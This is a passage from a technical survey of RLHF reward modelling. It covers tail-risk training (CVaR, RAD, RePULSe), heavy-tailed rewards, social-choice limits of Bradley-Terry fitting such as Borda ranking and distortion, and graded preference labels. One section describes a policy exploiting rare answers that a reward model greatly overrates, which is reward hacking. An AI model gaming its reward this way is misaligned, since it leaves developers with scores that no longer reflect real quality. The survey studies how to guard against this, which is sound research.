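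These figures again come from the models that supplied the training rewards. As a check, Liu and colleagues had another language model, Gemma 4, rate the answers for safety. On harmful requests, it rated the separately trained policies safer than the adjustable one in 52 to 56 percent of comparisons, and the simpler alternatives safer than the adjustable one in less than half. This broadly agrees with the cost model's results. But none of the policies compared was trained to maximise the ordinary average, so these comparisons can't show whether training on CVaR is safer than ordinary RLHF. A win rate is also a poor measure of how bad the worst answers are.

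CVaR concerns uneven results across answers, unlike RVPO's penalty for uneven results across the goals for a single answer.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from dominance. Their method, RAD, aims for a policy whose costs are stochastically smaller than those of a reference policy, so that high costs become less likely at every level. Exact dominance is hard to train for, so they replace it with a number:

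improvement = ∫₀¹ max(q_u(reference cost) − q_u(new cost), 0) du.

The policy must keep this number above a chosen minimum while it maximises helpfulness. This replacement loses the main advantage of dominance, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps between quantiles. Nonlinearly rescaling the costs can therefore change whether a policy meets the minimum.

The formula also ignores quantiles where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the new policy has a cost of −3 in 90 percent of cases and 20 in the other 10 percent. The improvement is 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, so the new policy would meet a required minimum of 1 despite its much higher costs in the tail. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive value does not guarantee dominance.

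RAD can also give each quantile a weight. With all the weight on the highest 10 percent of costs, the improvement in this example would be zero and the policy would fail. The weights connect RAD to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles that give at least as much weight to worse outcomes as to better ones. The mean and CVaR are special cases. A developer can therefore choose how cautious to be, but the quantiles in the average are still scores from the cost model.

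Chittepu and colleagues report that RAD made answers more harmless than *Safe RLHF* did while keeping helpfulness competitive. RAD's answers were also more harmless on HarmBench, whose harmful requests come from outside the training data. This is evidence that the method works on new prompts, but it doesn't show whether a cost of 10 is twice as serious as a cost of 5.

### Making rare failures rarer

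As training succeeds, bad answers become too rare for the policy to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of requests. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad answers that the policy might still give, then lowers the policy's probability of giving them. The second model tries to produce each answer in proportion to

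π(y|x) · exp(−b · r(x, y)),

where π is the current policy and b is a positive constant. This is exponential tilting in reverse. Prompt offsets cancel, but the sizes of the gaps matter. With b = 1, an answer that scores −5 gets 55 times as much extra weight as one that scores −1, but only 2.7 times as much if its score is −2.

Zhao and colleagues also briefly tried a target that includes every answer scoring below a cut-off, regardless of how far below, and it did worse than the exponential version. They suspect that the exponential version always steers the second model towards lower scores, while the cut-off gives it nothing to learn from if no sample falls below. The sizes of the scores may therefore be useful for search even if they don't measure harm.

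In one small experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured success separately from the reward. DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, but a completion counted as bad if it contained a word from a hand-picked list of mostly swear words. There were few enough possible completions to calculate the probability of a bad one directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then almost stopped, whereas RePULSe continued to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

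In the larger experiments, which used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad answers. An answer counted as bad if its training reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger, and the test of resistance to adversarial prompts used the same cut-offs. These results show that RePULSe makes low scores rarer, but whether it also makes harmful answers rarer depends on what the low scores mean and whether one cut-off suits every prompt.

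### When extreme scores dominate

Very high scores can be dangerous too, because a policy may find rare answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose the starting model gives such an answer once in a billion cases, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013. At that same divergence, the average reward rises by 0.1 if the answer scores 100 points more than the others, and by 100 if it scores 100,000 points more.

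This is the problem of heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, with the average taken under the starting model. In the example, it is 6.9.

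Their bound uses a tail parameter θ, which is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for heavy tails. If D is the Rényi divergence, training can raise the average reward by at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the spread of the rewards and c is a constant that depends on θ and the order of the divergence. The bound limits how far the learned reward can rise, so it guards against overrated answers. It doesn't limit the harm done by the worst answers.

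The same ranking can have scores with light or heavy tails, depending on the scale. Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute value of each score to the power κ and kept its sign, which preserves the order of the answers. If the original scores have normal-like tails, θ falls from 2 to 2/κ. With κ = 8, 1/θ rises from 0.5 to 4.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on such scores, and its quality was tracked with a stronger reward model that played no part in training. With the KL penalty and κ at 6, 8 or 10, the stronger model's scores for the trained model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, they usually rose and levelled off. A change that would not affect best-of-n could therefore ruin ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty.

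The experiment was a stress test. Zhang and colleagues note that common reward models appear roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But in another experiment, a policy that searched for high-reward token strings produced heavier tails without artificial stretching.

### Can comparisons separate poor answers from catastrophic ones?

Catastrophic answers and merely useless ones both lose nearly every comparison with an ordinary answer, so the Bradley-Terry loss does little to separate their scores. Widening the score gap on a pair from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38, while widening it from 5 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.007.

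Direct comparisons between catastrophic and poor answers would help, but random sampling rarely produces them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is catastrophic and 5 percent are poor. A million random pairs would contain about 200 catastrophic answers, with only about 10 of them paired with a poor one. Safety datasets such as Meta's for *Llama 2* are better in this respect because they contain many pairs of unsafe answers.

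Even ideal votes would leave the low end of the scale compressed. A gap of 20 points between two answers means that only about one vote in 485 million favors the lower-scoring one. If a poor answer scores 5 points below an ordinary one, a catastrophic answer that is a thousand times as bad should score 5,000 points below it, a gap that direct votes could never measure. Chains of intermediate answers could produce larger gaps, but their size would depend on the number of noticeable steps between the answers, not on the harm.

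This compression can distort a risk measure. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, useless ones −5 and catastrophic ones −7. One policy gives a useless answer in 2 percent of cases, and another gives a catastrophic answer in 1 percent. All their other answers are ordinary. CVaR here is the average score over the worst 2 percent of cases, which is −5 for the first policy and −3.5 for the second, so it ranks the policy that causes catastrophes as less risky. The ranking is the same for any catastrophic score above −10.

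### Would the right order be enough?

A defender of these methods could reply that training on the worst answers may help even if their scores have the wrong sizes. If the most harmful answers have the lowest scores, the method concentrates on the right cases. If the policy can also avoid those answers without making others worse, the new policy dominates the old one whatever the sizes of the scores. RePULSe's small experiment, in which bad words became rarer with almost no drop in average reward, fits this description.

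The reply is reasonable when safety can be improved with little loss of helpfulness, but it fails when the two conflict, because the sizes of the scores then determine how much helpfulness to give up. It also depends on the reward model ordering the worst answers correctly, and the lowest-scoring answers will include harmless ones that the model misjudged. If 1 percent of answers are harmful and the model wrongly gives equally low scores to another 1 percent, half of the lowest-scoring 2 percent are harmless.

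There is little evidence about that order. Zhao and colleagues read low-scoring answers to choose their cut-offs. Most answers below the cut-offs were egregiously bad, while nonsense and irrelevant text usually scored somewhat higher. This is encouraging, but the check was informal, and some undesirable answers scored above the cut-offs.

A better test would need severity labels that don't come from the reward model. Experts could sort low-scoring answers into categories such as useless, harmful and catastrophic, which would show whether the scores put them in the right order. Developers could then train one policy on the original scores and another on scores with the low end stretched, for example by multiplying each score's distance below a cut-off by ten, which would keep the ranking the same. If experts found the same number of answers in each category from both policies, the order of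 the scores would have been enough for that task. If not, the counts would show which categories became more or less common under each spacing.

Liu and colleagues suggest a similar evaluation, in which people score several answers to each prompt and researchers average the worst scores. Counting the answers in each category would avoid treating the raters' scale as cardinal, as that average does. Either evaluation would need many answers, since researchers would have to inspect about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A model trained to find low-scoring answers could shorten the search, but it would tend to miss harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.

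## What do the scores mean when people disagree?

If 73 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model scores A one point higher than B. The votes could come from people who all lean slightly towards A, or from a group in which 73 percent are certain of A and 27 percent are certain of B. A score gap fitted to many people's choices therefore mixes how many prefer an answer with how strongly they prefer it.

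Suppose each user values every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses according to

P(user prefers A) = σ(β · (u(A) − u(B))),

where u is that user's own utility. The number β, called the temperature, sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more, and a higher β means more reliable choices. (It is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol.) With β = 5, a mild majority can outvote a strong minority:

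| Users | Preference | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | A by 0.3 | 82% |
| 30% | B by 0.9 | 1% |
| Everyone | B by 0.06 on average | 58% |

A reward model fitted to these votes gives A a lead of log(0.576/0.424), or about 0.30. But B's average utility is higher by 0.3 · 0.9 − 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.06. More votes would only make the estimate of 0.30 more precise.

The curve of σ causes the reversal. Users who prefer B by 0.45 already choose it 90 percent of the time, so doubling their preference to 0.9 lowers A's overall win rate only from 60 to 58 percent. The same change moves the difference in average utility from 0.075 in A's favour to 0.06 in B's. If the chance of choosing A instead rose linearly, from 0 at a difference of −1 to 100 percent at a difference of 1, A would win 47 percent of the votes and the majority would favour B, which has the higher average utility.

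A second population, in which everyone prefers A by 0.061, would also choose A 57.6 percent of the time. If each user votes once, the two populations produce the same data, even though B is better for the first and A is better for the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats alignment as a kind of voting, explains that any curve other than a straight line creates this ambiguity. Unlimited votes from one user with a known β would reveal that user's gap, but pooling one vote from each of many users does not reveal the average gap.

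### Whose preferences count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much influence the usual fit gives each person. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that feature differences between paired answers are normally distributed. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of users' own weights, with each user counted in proportion to the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs. On the pair above, this variance is 0.15 for someone in the majority and 0.011 for someone in the minority. People who nearly always make the same choice, perhaps because they care most or know most, have the least influence.

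Their remedy, the sign estimator, learns only which answer the majority prefers in each pair and ignores the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the order of the average utilities if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that strong feelings are as common on one side as on the other. The opening example breaks that condition, and the sign estimator would also rank A first there.

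One test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs. The usual fit disagreed with the average utilities on 12 to 13 percent of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8 percent, although the simulated population was not exactly symmetric. The "true" utilities were fitted to a language model's guesses, so the size of the error among real users could be quite different.

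*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the weighting problem in terms of sources of training data. RLHF can settle at a point where giving one source more weight would raise average utility and giving another more weight would lower it, as long as these effects cancel on average. With the best possible weights, neither change would raise average utility, but finding those weights requires knowing the utilities.

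### Bradley-Terry training as a voting rule

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by Borda score, which comes from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the answers used for comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed this result for Bradley-Terry training on the votes of people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the fact that each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate at the minimum of the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average.

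This holds with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of votes, B beats C in 70 percent, and C beats A in 55 percent. Such a cycle can occur even if every voter is consistent. Counting an answer against itself as a half, the Borda scores are:

| Answers drawn for comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 51.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% |
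| A 45%, B 45%, C 10% | 54.0% | 47.5% | 43.3% |

B comes first in one case and A in the other, although nobody changed their mind. Paraphrases of C would have a similar effect, because each would count as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer.

Borda scores favour answers that do reasonably well against everything, and critics say this rewards blandness. If developers first reduce several votes on each pair to the majority's choice, they get Copeland scores instead, which count how many opponents an answer beats.

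If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher Borda score. Real reward models can break this guarantee because they also share weights between answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features can rank the unanimously preferred answer lower, because the weights that best fit the disputed pairs put this pair in the wrong order.

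### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves.

The worst case is over all populations of users who choose by the formula above, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1, as the number of comparisons grows without limit. If the majority in the opening example values A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 0.9, the average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.27 for B. A method that picks A has a ratio of 0.27/0.21, or about 1.29, on this population.

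They prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The bound applies when there are many possible answers. Their proof constructs a population whose votes reveal nothing, which is easy to follow with numbers for β = 5. A minority of 2.47 percent values one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01.

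Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. A preference of 0.01 shifts a user's chance of choosing an answer by 1.25 percentage points. A preference of 1 is 100 times as strong but shifts it by only 49 points, because σ levels off. The minority's strong preference therefore only just balances the majority's weak one. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others. Because all the win rates are 50 percent, a method can only guess which answer is special. With many answers, it nearly always guesses wrong and loses a factor of about 2.5 in average utility.

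Several votes from each person could help. Suppose users in this population compare the special answer with two others, and their two choices are independent given their utilities. They choose the special answer both times in 25.6 percent of cases, compared with 25.0 percent for any other answer. A method could use that difference, but ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats the two votes as unrelated. Gölz and colleagues show that extra votes don't remove the bound for methods that, like RLHF, avoid favouring an answer that loses to every other. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under assumptions about how utilities depend on an answer's features. Response times may also provide information about the strength of preferences.

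### What Nash learning guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy using a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, without reducing the votes to scores. It treats the choice of a policy as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the player whose policy gives the answers people prefer more often wins. NLHF looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

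For a single prompt with no KL limit, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can pick at random among several answers. In the cycle above, it gives A 57 percent of the time, B 14 percent and C 29 percent. Always giving any one of these answers would win exactly half the votes against the lottery. These probabilities depend on the win rates but not on how often each pair appeared in the data. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

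Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The best policy cannot beat the NLHF policy more than half the time. Straight lines above and below the curve of σ turn that fact about votes into one about averages:

0 ≤ ¼ · U(NLHF) − ℓ · U(best), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Here U is average utility, ¼ is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is the average slope of σ between 0 and β. The ratio U(best)/U(NLHF) is therefore at most ¼/ℓ, which equals the lower bound. At β = 5, this bound is 0.25/0.0987, or about 2.5.

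For RLHF without a KL limit, a similar argument uses the straight lines twice, so the upper bound is the square of this number. As β grows, the true worst case for RLHF is at least about β, which is twice that of NLHF. Direct preference optimization is equivalent to RLHF in this model, so the same results apply.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL limit |
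|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider a 1 percent chance of such a mistake plausible and call the resulting guarantee for NLHF quite reasonable. Still, NLHF cannot recover information that the votes don't contain. In the opening example it would always give A, because A wins 58 percent of the time. It also doesn't score answers, so a developer can't use it to set a cut-off or supply a term in a weighted sum.

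### When a KL limit makes the loss larger

RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, which looks like this with numbers for β = 5:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
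| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

Suppose 99 percent of the answers drawn for comparison are C. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how they do against C. B does better against C, so it gets the higher score, even though A wins 71 percent of direct votes against B. This would do no harm if the policy could always give C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B about equally often and almost never gives C. A KL limit of log 2 then lets training move nearly all the probability to A or to B, but not to C. RLHF picks B and loses a factor of about 6.5. NLHF picks A because it compares the policies that the limit allows.

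In constructions of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. If the data collection also favours particular pairs instead of drawing the two answers independently, the distortion cannot be bounded in terms of β alone. NLHF's guarantee, which is relative to the best policy within the same KL limit, still holds in both cases.

The construction depends on most comparisons involving an answer that the policy hardly ever gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom worked on the original result, argue that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse RLHF with bounded rewards and find that, in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion is proportional to β · B, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the log of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in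 the starting model. If the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

This reply is strong if the developer collects comparisons of answers from the model that is about to be trained. It is weaker if the developer reuses a public dataset of answers from other models, or continues training after the policy has moved far from the answers that people judged. It also doesn't remove the basic loss of about β/2, which comes from the votes themselves.

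A related problem affects leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which has ranked language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different tasks. According to Gölz and colleagues, the top-ranked model could in the worst case give users about β times less average utility than another model on the list. They are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because some ways of favouring particular pairs allow an unlimited loss of utility.

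### Comparing strength of preference between people

Averaging over users counts one person's 0.9 three times as much as another person's 0.3. Even unlimited votes from every user could not establish that this is right, because choices reveal only β multiplied by the difference in utility. In the opening example, the minority's votes fit a preference of 0.9 with β = 5 and a preference of 0.3 with β = 15 equally well. In the second case, the minority cares no more than the majority but votes more consistently, and A has the higher average by 0.12. Gölz and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that everyone has the same β.

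The range from 0 to 1 is another assumption about how people compare, because it limits how much anyone's preference can count. Aouad and colleagues give an example without such a limit. With β = 1, 70 percent of users prefer an option by 1 and 30 percent dislike it by M. The option wins more than half the votes however large M is, so the harm from choosing it has no upper limit.

Distortion also requires a utility scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 0.1 to every utility in the opening example changes no one's choices and leaves the difference in averages at 0.06, but it lowers the ratio from 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 to 0.37/0.31 = 1.19.

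Asking people for numbers doesn't settle how to compare preferences across people either. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators what they would pay for a better answer, and suggest dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation. This only changes the unit for any one person, but comparing the results across people assumes that everyone's values have the same spread. If A and B were the only answers, every user's preference would then have the same size, and A would win by 70 to 30.

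Some people would also reject average utility as the aim. Aouad and colleagues defend it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the preferences of individuals and of society all meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a developer still has to decide how to compare people.

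Other aims give more weight to equality. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of the users' utilities. One comparison per person is not enough to maximize Nash welfare, because an evenly split vote could come from people who are all indifferent or from two groups with strong opposing views.

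*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the rule an AI system uses to combine preferences from the standard by which people judge the result. A developer could use Borda scores because they tend to produce acceptable compromises from limited data, without believing that the scores measure social value. High distortion is a serious objection to a method only if average utility is part of the standard.

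### Measured losses and separate answers for groups

Worst-case populations may be rare, and distortion has rarely been measured on real ones. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person for training. They then used held-out people's ratings to calculate distortion for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise, comparing each group's average utility with that of the best fixed mix of coffees for the group.

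A second test used six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 different personas. In both tests, the simulated choices always followed the ratings. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
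| A policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

When choices always follow the ratings, β is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, so losses of this size are mild compared with what it allows. With less reliable choices (β = 4), the worst-group figure for NLHF on coffee was almost the same, at 1.27. But Brodkey and colleagues did not test RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt. They also assumed that a rating means the same thing for everyone.

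On coffee, NLHF did worse for the worst-off group than choosing at random. It raised the population's average utility but lowered the average for several groups. The third method avoids much of this harm by learning a different mix for each combination of groups, still from one comparison per person. Brodkey and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

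Giving people different answers also reduces the need to compare one person's preferences with another's. In the opening example, a system could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and it needs only the order of each user's preferences to do this. With the utilities used earlier, average utility would be 0.48, compared with 0.27 for giving everyone B. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation also cannot settle a choice that affects other people, such as whether to help a user write a message that could harm someone else.

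## Can annotators say how much better one answer is?

Instead of inferring the strength of a preference from votes, developers can ask about it. Suppose an annotator reads two answers to a question about drug doses, one of which contains a dangerous mistake. A developer could ask for a rating of each answer from 0 to 4, or for a graded comparison such as "slightly better" or "much better". A third option is to ask what the annotator would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The developer could also offer a choice between two improvements, one certain and the other only probable. These questions produce different scales:

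| Question | What one reply provides | What has to be true before its sizes are usable |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of each answer | A position on a scale shared by all prompts | Every step on the scale matters equally |
| Graded comparison | A size class for the gap | "Much better" means the same on every prompt, and something fixes the distances between classes |
| Willingness to pay | A number for the gap | Money is worth the same in every question and to every annotator |
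| Choice between lotteries | A limit on the ratio of two gaps | The annotator's choices meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions |

Ratings fix the level of a prompt's scores, which helped reward models select good answers from a pool. But as with any questionnaire with numbered steps, the numbers may not be proportional to what they measure. Whitfill and Slocum point out that we can't assume an answer rated 5 out of 5 is five times as good as one rated 1.

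### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected ratings and graded comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid if both were too bad to be worth comparing. The researchers left those labels out, so the dataset has little information about how much worse a catastrophic answer is than a useless one.

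Three to five people judged most pairs, and they often disagreed about strength. Their raw verdicts scored 0.49 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The researchers then kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even these were far apart, as well as the 22 percent where the average rounded to zero. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.88, but mostly because these steps remove disagreement.

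The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, although the same people gave both in one sitting. Comparisons were also finer than ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label. The ratings model learned to predict helpfulness by minimising squared error. For the comparisons, they tried the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that use the stated strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

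- margin loss: −log σ(gap − m)
- scaled loss: −m · log σ(gap)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for *Llama 2*, pushes the gap between the two answers' rewards to exceed m. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the dataset.

| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
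| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons scored within 0.3 points of each other on RewardBench once the loss used the preference strengths that annotators stated. Combining the two methods scored higher than either alone, and a further adjustment of the network's weights raised the score to 94.1 percent. But RewardBench tests only ranking, so these results are not evidence that a "much better" answer gets a reward gap of the right size.

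The strengths made little difference when Wang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a language model directly. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the three losses led to scores of 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The margin of error was almost 3 points.

### What a strength label does to the loss

An example shows how these losses use strength. Suppose a network cannot tell ten pairs apart, except that one answer in each pair has a certain feature, such as a friendly opening. The answer with the feature is slightly better in seven pairs and much worse in three. The network has to give all ten pairs the same gap, and a positive gap favours the feature:

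| Loss | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 |
| Margin, with m = 1 and 3 | 1.31 |
| Scaled, with m = 1 and 3 | −0.25 |
| Scaled, with m = 1 and 2 | 0.15 |

Under the scaled loss, three strong preferences outweigh seven slight ones because they count as nine votes against seven. Under the margin loss they cannot, because a pair's effect on the gap is the slope of its loss, which never exceeds 1, however large the margin. The scaled loss raises that limit to 3, so it can change which answers score higher. This may be why it did better on RewardBench.

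The example also shows that the scaled loss depends on weights the annotators did not choose. The weights are the developer's guess about relative importance, and if "much better" counts twice as much as "slightly better" instead of three times, the network favours the feature again. Like the ordinary loss, the scaled loss does not determine the size of the gap on a pair that has a single label and that the network can distinguish from all others.

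Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the labels a numerical meaning instead. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the answer. If Z is the share that corresponds to the label, the loss is

L = −Z · log σ(gap) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−gap).

A label of 0.75 now has a best gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, even if only one annotator judged the pair. The method assumes that annotators' estimates are right on average. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

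If the assumption holds, a graded label measures the same thing as a vote, with less noise. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, graded labels and ordinary votes give the same average loss for every reward model. Their graded labels can therefore estimate win rates from fewer comparisons, but they have all the limits of win rates as a measure of importance.

The experiments used no human labels. A large reward model supplied the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from that share. Small reward models trained on five-level labels reached 81.0 and 85.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 76.7 and 82.4 percent for those trained on simulated votes. These results confirm that less noisy labels help, but whether people can estimate such shares without bias remains untested.

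Liu and colleagues also report that developers discard much of this information. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators chose among four strengths of preference. Meta then kept only the pairs of answers with the two strongest ratings and treated those two ratings as the same.

### Learning the boundaries between labels

The developer sets all the weights, margins and percentages described above. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the boundaries between labels from the data, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. The paper assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap with some random error, then picks the label whose boundaries the perceived gap falls between.

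Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the same values below zero for the other answer. A perceived gap between 0.5 and 1.5 produces the label "slightly better", one between 1.5 and 3 produces "better", and one above 3 produces "much better". If the error follows the logistic curve and the true gap is s, the probability of "better" is

σ(3 − s) − σ(1.5 − s).

With a true gap of 2, an annotator would choose "much better" 27 percent of the time, "better" 35 percent, "slightly better" 20 percent and "about equal" 11 percent, and would prefer the other answer 8 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If people needed a far larger gap to say "much better" than to say "better", the top threshold would move up.

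This model can in principle recover the size of the gap between two answers, because gaps add up. If annotators call A slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, then each gap is below the threshold for "better" (ignoring errors). If they also call A much better than C, the threshold for "much better" must be less than twice the threshold for "better". Enough such chains would determine the spacing of the labels. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Afsharrad and colleagues used, has only two answers per prompt in each comparison task, so the network has to build these chains from different prompts. That works only if "much better" means the same for a poem as for a medical answer. Annotators may instead judge each pair by what is usual for that kind of prompt, in which case the labels would not show how much the prompts differ in importance.

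The unit is also partly arbitrary. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, and the strength of that penalty partly determines how large a score gap "much better" represents.

They trained three language models as reward models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons. The main version of their method had the highest average in seven. In the other five, a margin loss, a scaled loss, fixed percentages or another version of their method did better. Learning the thresholds is therefore a reasonable default, but its advantage in ranking answers is inconsistent.

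Their most relevant test measured how well the model predicts the strength of a preference on new pairs. On 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label (out of seven) 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time. On HelpSteer3, a later dataset, the figures were about 55 and 85 percent. Strength labels evidently contain a pattern that a network can learn, though the model often confuses neighbouring labels.

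The penalty on thresholds also keeps all the ordinal model's scores small, so a point on its scale may be a much larger difference than a point on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scale. To compare the two models' errors, one would first have to divide each model's score gaps by their typical size. Afsharrad and colleagues compare the raw gaps. When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the wrong answer led by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for the Bradley-Terry model, which they see as an 87 percent reduction in the severity of errors.

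The researchers also shifted strength labels by one level, and RewardBench accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every label. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb such errors. The result also means that RewardBench is a poor test of whether the original strength labels were right.

A more cautious method uses preference strength only to order comparisons. *ResponseRank* does this with labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, and it ranks only comparisons made by the same annotator against each other, because people may use the labels differently. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 0.6 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry's, a difference well within chance (p = 0.41). The paper suggests that the difference was small because stated strengths are noisy and too few of the comparisons had different labels.

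### A distribution over ratings

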